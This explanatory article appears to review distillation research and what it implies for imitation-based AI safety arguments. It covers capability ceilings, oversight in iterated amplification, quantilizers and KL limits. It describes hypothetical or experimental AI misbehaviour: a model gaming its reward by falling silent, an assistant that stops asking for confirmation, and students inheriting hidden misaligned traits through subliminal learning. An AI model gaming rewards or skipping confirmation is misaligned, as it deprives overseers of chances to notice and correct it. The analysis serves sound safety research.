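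The order of the tests matters because the filter and greedy decoding remove many of the same mistakes. When the developer takes one away, the other still removes most of them. The way the developer equalises the temperatures also matters. Running both models greedily, instead of both at temperature 1, cuts the lead from five points to two, so temperature accounts for three points even when the developer tests it first.

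Averaging over the two original orders credits temperature and the filter with two points each. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to share credit, but no single experiment in the table would show the filter to be worth two points. Publishing the whole table is more informative.

Causes can also depend on each other. The GPT-2 model needed both many simulated experts and a low temperature to beat those experts, so whichever condition a developer removed first would seem to account for the entire gain.

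Measuring shares this small also requires very large tests. For models at this level of accuracy, measuring the difference between two models' scores with a standard error of half a point takes about 7,500 questions, even if both answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

### Which mistakes disappear

An average score doesn't show which mistakes a student avoids and which it adds. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, examined individual mistakes in a particle physics task. Their networks identify which jets (sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider) came from a top quark. They set each network to accept half of the top-quark jets, then counted how many of about 200,000 other jets it wrongly accepted.

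A teacher with 2.1 million parameters wrongly accepted about 510. The table gives the same count for a student with less than a tenth as many parameters.

| Wrongly accepted jets | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Jets the teacher also accepts | 329 | 372 |
| Jets the teacher rejects | 185 | 87 |
| Total | 514 | 459 |

Distillation made the student repeat 43 more of the teacher's mistakes but removed 98 others. The distilled student beat its teacher because it avoided about 140 of the teacher's mistakes and added only 87 of its own. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did, so the extra shared mistakes weren't just hard cases that any network would get wrong.

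The study also includes two of the tests above. The control student only matched the teacher, so the teacher's predictions contributed to the distilled student's lead. Averaging three separately trained copies of the teacher reduced its mistakes to about 450, roughly as many as the distilled student made, so removing variation between training runs could by itself explain a lead of this size. But the students also trained on true labels. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that both the labels and regularization helped, but their effects can't be separated without a student trained only on the teacher's predictions.

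*Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides inputs into those where the student has the smaller error and those where the teacher does. The student wins overall if its total advantage on the first group exceeds its total deficit on the second. This is arithmetic, so it shows which inputs to examine but doesn't explain why the student does better on them. On a task of finding medical terms in Japanese text, a 3-billion-parameter student, which learned from true labels as well as from its 8-billion-parameter teacher, scored 0.711 to the teacher's 0.667. The student's leads on individual examples added up to 33.3 and the teacher's to 20.4. Across all the tasks, the teacher was still slightly ahead, at 0.773 to 0.763, even though the researchers had picked the student's best checkpoint.

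Splitting a test by the teacher's results can mislead. Suppose a teacher has a 50% chance of solving each question, and the student is the same model run a second time. The student scores about 50% both on the questions the teacher failed and on the ones it solved, while the teacher scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second. The two seem to have very different strengths although they are identical. To avoid this, researchers can sort the questions using one set of the teacher's attempts and score the teacher on a separate set of attempts.

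### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

A student's lead can also shrink later in training. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation on tasks with many steps, such as heating an apple and putting it on a table in a simulated household. The teacher, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, completed 68.9% of the household tasks. A much smaller Gemma student started at 16.5%, peaked at 82.8% and ended at 73.7%. The peak is slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to find it, but a 14-point lead on 274 tasks is too large for that to explain fully.

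On tasks the teacher usually failed, the student's success rate fell from 57.4% at the peak to 38.8% at the end. On tasks the teacher usually solved, it fell only from 94.5% to 89.7%. An average taken after training would have hidden most of what the student gained and lost.

Zhong and colleagues explain the pattern with a task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher makes each one correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of the time. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. If training quickly raises the weak decision to 83% while barely changing the strong one, the student's success rate reaches about 0.99 × 0.83 = 82%. Further training lowers the strong decision to 83% as well, and the student's success rate falls to the teacher's 69%, even though the student gets closer to the teacher throughout training.

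In this simple model, the student's advantage is prior knowledge, but the real students are harder to classify. In a version of the training that protected the student's successful choices, those choices had a median probability of only 0.2% before training, so the student must have learned most of them during training. That version ended at 88.9%, but it used an outside signal, namely which attempts had succeeded.

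In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth. Nobody can measure the distance to the truth for natural text, so they used a language model, which they called the oracle, as the truth. They trained a teacher on the oracle's answers and a student on the teacher's, then used KL divergence to measure how far the student was from the teacher and from the oracle.

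When the student made up to 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's answers, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Both measurements used prompts outside the training data. In ordinary overfitting, the student would also have moved away from the teacher on such prompts. The effect was stronger when the training data covered fewer prompts. It did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers during training, or when the student made only one to three passes.

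Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. With new answers, the student's distance from the teacher followed a straight line when plotted against training time on logarithmic scales, but with the fixed data, it departed from that line when teacher hacking began. These are distances between distributions of text, so a student that moves away from the oracle won't necessarily score lower on a test.

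Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove that agreement with the teacher can fail completely as a guide to the truth. In their model, the truth depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. Making this factor more important increases the student's error relative to the truth, but doesn't change its training or its error relative to the teacher. They contrast this with earlier models in which the teacher was only noisy and a student could become more accurate than its teacher.

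### Comparing how agents work

Two agents with the same score can approach a task very differently. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, reduced the work of ten coding agents to sequences of actions, such as searching files, editing and running tests. From these sequences alone, a classifier could identify which agent produced a new sequence 85.7% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

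One agent was a 32-billion-parameter student that had learned from recordings of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at work. Oderinwale compared how often the two used each action with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where p and q are the two agents' action frequencies and H is entropy in bits. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for agents with no actions in common. The student and its teacher had a divergence of 0.25, compared with 0.52 for models of different generations from the same family and 0.53 for one model running in two different software frameworks. The student had therefore picked up much of its teacher's way of working. Its choice of actions was also more concentrated than the teacher's, by 0.41 bits of entropy, as one would expect if imitation had removed some of the teacher's variation.

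It is less clear whether copying the teacher's habits made the student more successful. Oderinwale suggests that it might have, because the student's successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns, compared with 19.3% for its failed ones. But easier tasks could also produce such a small difference by making both agents' work more alike.

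## What each explanation implies for safety guarantees based on imitation

Some arguments that an AI system is safe rely on it imitating people, or a model that people already trust. They make one of two claims. The ceiling claim is that an imitator can't do anything its demonstrator couldn't do, so a copy of harmless people can't have dangerous abilities. The closeness claim is that an imitator won't do anything its demonstrator would be unlikely to do, so a copy of careful people won't cause a disaster.

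An imitator can be close to its demonstrator and still be more capable, for example if it does the accounts just as a careful accountant would but never makes a mistake. It can also be less capable without being close, for example if it does the accounts very badly and sometimes deletes the ledgers.

### The capability ceiling

The best argument for a ceiling on the imitator's score is that an exact copy would score the same as its demonstrator, and imitation training pushes the imitator towards that copy, mistakes included. Some of the evidence also supports a ceiling. Chess models trained on strong players play worse than those players, and small models trained on ChatGPT's conversations scored far below it on tests with known answers.

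*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers and writes down the product followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that must predict the primes from the product has to factor it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers this way, but the example shows that imitation training can keep rewarding ability far beyond the writer's.

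The case for the ceiling also assumes that the imitator and its demonstrator work from the same information, since otherwise even an exact copy could score differently. In the example, the writer knew the primes before the product, but the model sees the product first, so a perfect model of the text could factor numbers that the writer couldn't. Writers of much published text had similar advantages. Scientists run an experiment before they write the results section, and an author may spend days revising a page that a model has to produce in one go.

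Yudkowsky also argues that an actor who can predict every error a person will make isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person. A model with this ability would still reproduce the errors when sampled at temperature 1, so it would score no higher than the person. Equal scores therefore don't show equal ability, and a developer might later bring out the model's extra ability with a different prompt or further training.

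Commenters on the post object that it describes what the training rewards, not what a real network learns, since a network may never get near the lowest possible loss. One adds that developers now use so many other kinds of training that the limits of pure text prediction matter little in practice. These objections are fair, but they don't show that an imitator can't outperform its demonstrators. How far a given model can exceed them remains open and depends on where its gain comes from.

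A gain from chance, style or evaluator exploitation doesn't break the ceiling, because the student isn't really better.

Denoising raises the limit on an imitator's performance to what a vote among the demonstrators could achieve. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* compares this to Francis Galton's report on a 1906 contest, in which the median of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A vote can't remove biases that people share, but it can greatly improve performance on long tasks when their errors vary. A person who gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 0.6% of the time. A greedy imitator completes it every time if the right step is always the person's most common choice. If the task is a cyberattack, knowing that no demonstrator could reliably complete it therefore gives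 little assurance that the imitator couldn't.

Pooling undermines safety arguments that rely on dangerous knowledge being scattered. If one group of demonstrators knows how to make a toxin and another knows how to spread it, a model trained on both may know how to do both. The model is still limited to what the demonstrators collectively know and what follows from that knowledge. A gain from regularization has a similar limit, since the student only makes better use of the data its teacher learned from.

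Prior knowledge and outside signals can remove the limit that the demonstrator's score would otherwise place on the student. A student with prior knowledge is limited by what it already knows, and a student trained with rewards is limited by what the rewards can teach it, so the demonstrator's score is a poor guide to what either student can do.

### An overseer that has to stay ahead

Iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, assumes that the overseer stays more capable than the single model it is training, so that it can notice if the model goes wrong. The overseer is a person working with many copies of the current model. In the amplification step, this team answers hard questions. In the distillation step, a new model learns to imitate the team so that it can answer faster and with less computation. Copies of the new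 model then help the person in the next round.

A student that outscores the team puts this assumption in doubt. If the gain comes from denoising, the team can answer each question several times and take a vote, which should restore its lead. If the gain comes from prior knowledge, the student may give answers for reasons that the team can't assess. A small lead for the student may still be tolerable, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

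The scheme also needs each copy to closely match what it imitates, because later rounds copy earlier copies. If each round preserves 97% of the team's tendency to ask before doing something risky, and amplification restores none of what is lost, only about 54% of that tendency remains after 20 rounds.

### How copying errors add up

The oldest results on closeness are about behavioural cloning, the method that produced the autopilots copied from pilots. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator acts differently from its demonstrator in a share ε of the situations the demonstrator gets into. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,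 state the bound as

imitator's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε.

One factor of T is there because the imitator has T chances to make its first error, so it makes one with probability at most Tε. The other is there because a single error can take the imitator into situations it never saw in training, where it may do badly at every remaining step.

The bound holds for any cost function, so a developer can set the cost to 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for anything else. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the imitator takes on average at most 2.5 more dangerous actions than the demonstrator in a 50-step task. In a 1,000-step task the limit is 1,000 more, so every step could be dangerous without exceeding the bound.

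Ross and colleagues improve on this by letting the imitator act and having the demonstrator label the situations it reaches. If the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u, the bound becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own situations. With u = 5, the bound for the 1,000-step task drops from 1,000 to 5. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid quadratic growth, even if the imitator can consult the demonstrator.

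According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the worst case is rarer than it seemed. The paper studies imitators trained with cross-entropy loss, as language models are. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the imitator uses one set of parameters for all steps, the bound grows only in proportion to T. If performance is judged only by whether a catastrophe happens, the bound doesn't grow with T at all. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse relative to their demonstrators on longer tasks.

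Quadratic growth returns when the demonstrator's choices are partly random and costs add up over the steps, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The main results also assume realizability, meaning that the imitator can represent the demonstrator exactly. Even then, the limit on catastrophes shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so reducing it to one in a million would take millions of them.

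### Quantilizers

Another approach lets the system depart from its demonstrator but limits how far. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The developer gives the quantilizer a goal and a model of what a person might do. It ranks the person's possible actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top share q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), in proportion to how often the person would take each one.

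Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property on which the guarantee rests. If P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability, then

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take any given action. Multiplying by each action's harm and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is also at most 1/q times the person's. If a person would cause a serious accident once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause one at most once in 1,000. This holds even if the quantilizer's goal doesn't account for accidents.

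Filtering a teacher's answers also limits how much more common any answer can become. If a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time and the developer keeps only its correct solutions, no solution becomes more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as common as before. An imitator can therefore stay close to its teacher even when an outside signal selects its training data. But the limit rises as the filter gets stricter. If the teacher solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a strange solution that happens to pass can become 1,000 times as common.

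The bound assumes that the side effects missing from the goal can only be harmful. Suppose half of a person's actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. The person's average is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher on the goal, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 100 units of harm every time. Carey proves that if side effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

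The theory also assumes that the developer knows P, but in practice a model has to learn it from examples. Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a misleading goal. They did better on the true goal than systems that maximised the misleading one. However, only the strictest quantilizer in one game did clearly better than plain imitation, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

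MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks from the top tenth at each of 50 steps, the factor of 10 can apply at every step, so the harm it causes is limited only to 10⁵⁰ times what the person would cause.

### Fifty ordinary choices

Greedy decoding has the same problem. Suppose that at each of 50 steps, a demonstrator picks its favourite option half the time and one of several others the rest of the time. A greedy imitator picks the favourite every time. The demonstrator would produce that exact sequence with probability 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵.

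A bound based on this ratio allows the imitator's expected cost to be 10¹⁵ times the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator causes a disaster in one task out of a billion, the bound allows the imitator a million disasters per task. The imitator can't cause more than one, so the bound rules nothing out. The cloning bound doesn't either, because the imitator differs from the demonstrator half of the time, which makes T²ε 2,500 × 0.5 = 1,250, while the highest possible cost is 50.

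Yet the demonstrator often takes each of these steps. If the options don't depend on earlier choices, the greedy sequence is more likely than any other sequence of 50 steps, since every other one contains at least one less popular option. It is improbable only because there are so many possible sequences.

The danger from the imitator depends on whether the effects of its choices accumulate. If the choices are greetings in 50 unrelated emails, always using the demonstrator's favourite is harmless. But suppose the demonstrator runs a warehouse and orders a tonne of a flammable chemical on half of all days. After 50 days, the demonstrator has ordered about 25 tonnes, and almost never more than 40. The imitator, which orders every day, has ordered 50. To rule out this kind of harm, a developer needs information about the task beyond the probabilities of each choice.

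### The assistant that stopped asking

Suppose a demonstrator asks for confirmation in 30% of risky cases and goes ahead without asking in the other 70%. A greedy imitator goes ahead every time. It may well score higher than the demonstrator on a test that rewards finished tasks, because it never stops to wait for an answer.

The change looks modest per case. Acting without confirmation rises from 70% to 100% of cases, which makes it 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as common. If 1% of unconfirmed actions go badly wrong and confirmation always prevents this, the failure rate rises from 0.7% to 1%.

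But questions also keep the person who receives them informed. Over ten risky cases, there is a 97% chance that the demonstrator asks at least once, which gives someone an opportunity to notice that the whole project is a bad idea. The greedy imitator never asks, and the same is true if its data come from a crowd in which 30% of people always ask and 70% never do. It drops the minority's caution, just as pruning could drop a pilot's rare but necessary recoveries.

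A reward can have nearly the same effect without greedy decoding. Developers usually train with rewards while penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities P. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best response to this is

Q(y) proportional to P(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward for output y and β is the strength of the penalty. If going ahead earns one point more than asking and β is 0.5, the share of cases in which the model asks falls from 30% to 5.5%.

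### An imitator that asks when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that departs from its demonstrator only by asking it for help more often. The imitator keeps a large set of possible models of the demonstrator and updates its confidence in each as it observes more actions. At each step, it takes the models it finds most plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

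Suppose two plausible models remain. One gives action A 50% and action B 50%, and the other gives A 40% and B 60%. The imitator takes A with probability 40% and B with probability 50%, and asks with probability 10%. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action on its own. If it hands the choice to the demonstrator with probability θ, each action becomes at most 1 + θ times as likely overall as under the demonstrator, and actions the demonstrator would never take remain impossible. With a 1% chance of handing over the choice at each of 100 steps, no sequence becomes more than 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely, compared with a factor of 10¹⁵ for the greedy imitator after 50 steps.

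Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero over time. They also simulated an assistant that learned three demanding clients' tastes in restaurants from a human travel agent. The assistant asked the agent about 487 times over 32,768 steps, though no client needed anything in most of those steps. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

Their theorem on rare events, "Preserving Unlikeliness", is more general, but its bound is very weak. Suppose there are two possible actions, the imitator initially assigns the true model a probability of 50%, and its settings keep that model among the plausible ones with 99% probability. For a single step, the theorem then limits an event's probability to less than 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below about 10⁻⁴²⁸. The theorem shows that a guarantee of this kind can exist in a world that never resets,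 but a developer couldn't use it to calculate a risk.

The design also relies on strong assumptions. The true demonstrator must be among the models the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The developer has to choose how many models to take seriously without knowing how much initial probability the imitator assigns to the true one. The people and systems around the imitator must react to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

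### Closeness to an imitator

Developers commonly use an imitator to keep a model safe when they train it with rewards. They limit the model's KL divergence from a base model that only predicts human text, on the theory that the model will then do nothing a person wouldn't do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this limit can fail even if the base model is an excellent imitator.

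The basic problem is that imitation training minimises the forward KL divergence, which hardly penalises a student for occasionally doing something its demonstrator never does. If a person would never wipe a disk and an otherwise exact imitator does so once in 1,000 times, the forward divergence is only 0.001. A second model that copies this imitator perfectly has a divergence of zero from it. Although both of these divergences are small, the second model's divergence from the person is infinite when measured in the reverse direction.

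In unfamiliar situations, an ideal imitator must assign some probability to many things the demonstrator might do, including simple ones that the demonstrator never would. If a rule such as "after the first power cut, stop replying" takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must give it a weight of at least about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million, relative to a rule that fits its data equally well without the change. A model trained with rewards can switch to the simple rule and incur the penalty for switching only once, however long it continues. More training data helps little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the limit on this penalty needed for safety rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

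They tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model. A model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned up to one point for each cheerful reply from a simulated student. An empty reply earned half a point. They limited the model's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats, units based on natural logarithms. A limit of 20 nats allows a model to always behave in a way that Mixtral would in only one conversation out of 485 million, even though it averages less than 0.08 nats per token over a 256-token conversation.

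With 20 nats of divergence, the model learned to say nothing, so that the student also said nothing and the model kept receiving half points. Nearly all of the divergence came at the start, because once a conversation is silent, Mixtral also predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the model did this only some of the time. An automatic judge preferred Mixtral's original conversations to those of the 20-nat model 89% of the time.

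The experiment shows that a model can stay close to an imitator while behaving as hardly any human teacher would. That behaviour isn't a catastrophe, and an imitator without a reward wouldn't seek it out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say that today's models are too weak to test the whole theory, which concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data.

Total variation distance would be a worse limit. The most efficient way to raise the expected reward within a distance of 0.02 is to move 2% of the probability to the single plan with the highest reward, even if the demonstrator would never consider it. A two-point lead can therefore come with a 2% chance of something terrible that the test happens to reward, though a developer might read the lead as a sign that the student has barely changed, since the score gap can't exceed the distance.

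Cohen, Bengio and colleagues recommend using the cautious imitator that asks for help as the anchor instead. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a model that stays close to it also stays close to the demonstrator. They acknowledge that this would probably limit how far a model can surpass people.

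### Traits that don't show in the scores

A student can also inherit more from its teacher than the developer intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. For example, the researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on the numbers alone. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats.

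A preference for cats is harmless, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that students can inherit misalignment in the same way. Removing suspicious content isn't a reliable defence. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that traits can still be passed on when the training text is faithfully paraphrased, and even when it contradicts the trait.

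Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Training the student on any of the teacher's outputs then moves its parameters in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved, so the student also picks up the teacher's other traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identifies what is transferred as a direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers largely prevented the transfer, even though the teacher was still instructed to love the animal.

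*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all of its parameters.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

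| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Typical rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin makes the transfer of traits between models much stronger, but it isn't necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training prompts cover a wide range of subjects, so a shared origin may matter less as the prompts become broader.

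On-policy distillation transmits preferences as well, even though the student writes all the text. Tang and colleagues screened out any text that mentioned the animal the teacher preferred, but the teacher's next-token probabilities still carried the preference. When they removed 43 animal names from the training loss, the effect fell sharply but didn't disappear.

Two students can do equally well on a test even if only one has inherited the hidden trait. When Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers for longer, the students got worse at predicting ordinary text, but the controls got worse by a similar amount without acquiring the preference. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) presents a training method that suppresses the hidden trait while preserving performance on the task.

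Testing the teacher may not reveal the risk either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents to give them a preference. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the beginning were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the preference.

### What a score gap says about closeness and values

If a student outscores its teacher by chance, the gap is not evidence of how closely the student matches the teacher or of what values it has. Equal scores are not evidence of these either, since two models with the same score can answer very differently. A student that scores higher because of its style has copied its teacher's form and perhaps some of its caution, as the small imitators of ChatGPT did, but it may know much less than its teacher.

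Evaluator exploitation is more worrying if the student learned it from a reward or a filter, because the student has then started to do whatever scores well, like the model that fell silent. If the student only memorised a few leaked answers, its behaviour elsewhere may not have changed.

With denoising, each choice the imitator makes is one the demonstrator often makes, so the imitator stays close to the demonstrator at each step but not over whole sequences. It keeps the values the demonstrator usually shows and loses those it shows only occasionally. Regularization also removes patterns that are weak in the data, which can include a safety habit that appears in so few examples that it looks like noise.

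With pooling, the student may be close to different people on different subjects. Suppose 1% of the people who wrote the training text are malicious. An exact imitator of the whole crowd acts maliciously about 1% of the time. But if those people wrote most of the text on breaking into computers, the student learns that subject mainly from them. It could pick up their attitudes along with their skills, through the same process that lets it learn chemistry from chemists.

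When a student outperforms its demonstrator because of prior knowledge, its lead is a sign that it has diverged from the demonstrator. Under the conditions of Charikar and colleagues' theorem, the student's gain over the demonstrator equals its disagreement with the demonstrator. The student's values may then come more from its earlier training than from the demonstrator, so evidence that the demonstrator is trustworthy provides less assurance about the student.

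A gain from an outside signal is only as safe as the signal. A filter that keeps a fraction q of the teacher's outputs can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1/q, but extrapolating beyond the teacher, as ExOPD does, has no fixed cap. If reward training has raised an action's probability from one in a million to one in 100, extrapolating with λ = 1.25 raises it by up to another factor of 10. This strengthens whatever the rewards taught, including behavior learned from mistaken rewards.

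Self-distillation needs particular care because a student that starts as a copy of its teacher is most likely to pick up the teacher's hidden traits through subliminal learning. Many of the newer methods start the student this way.

### Departures that make a model safer

One could reply that exact imitation isn't the goal, because demonstrators make dangerous mistakes. If a person accidentally types a destructive command once in 1,000 commands, there is a 63% chance of at least one such accident in the next 1,000. A greedy imitator that has learned the person's usual commands makes none. If the demonstrator asks for confirmation in 70% of risky cases instead of 30%, a greedy imitator always asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator is designed to depart from its demonstrator, which makes it safer.

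This reply is convincing when the developer understands the departure. The effect of greedy decoding follows from the model's probabilities, so a developer can list the situations in which it changes behaviour most and check which behaviours disappear. The developer can then add exceptions, such as a rule that the assistant asks for confirmation whenever the demonstrator would do so at least 10% of the time. The assistant that had stopped asking would then ask in all of those risky cases.

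Such a list is much harder to make when the gain comes from prior knowledge or a reward. The developer can see that the student disagrees with the demonstrator and is right more often on the test, but can't tell from this how the student will behave in situations the test doesn't cover.

Departing from the demonstrator's behavior in a safer direction can also lower an imitator's score. An assistant that always asks finishes fewer tasks in an hour than a demonstrator who asks 30% of the time, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest will discard the one that always asks.
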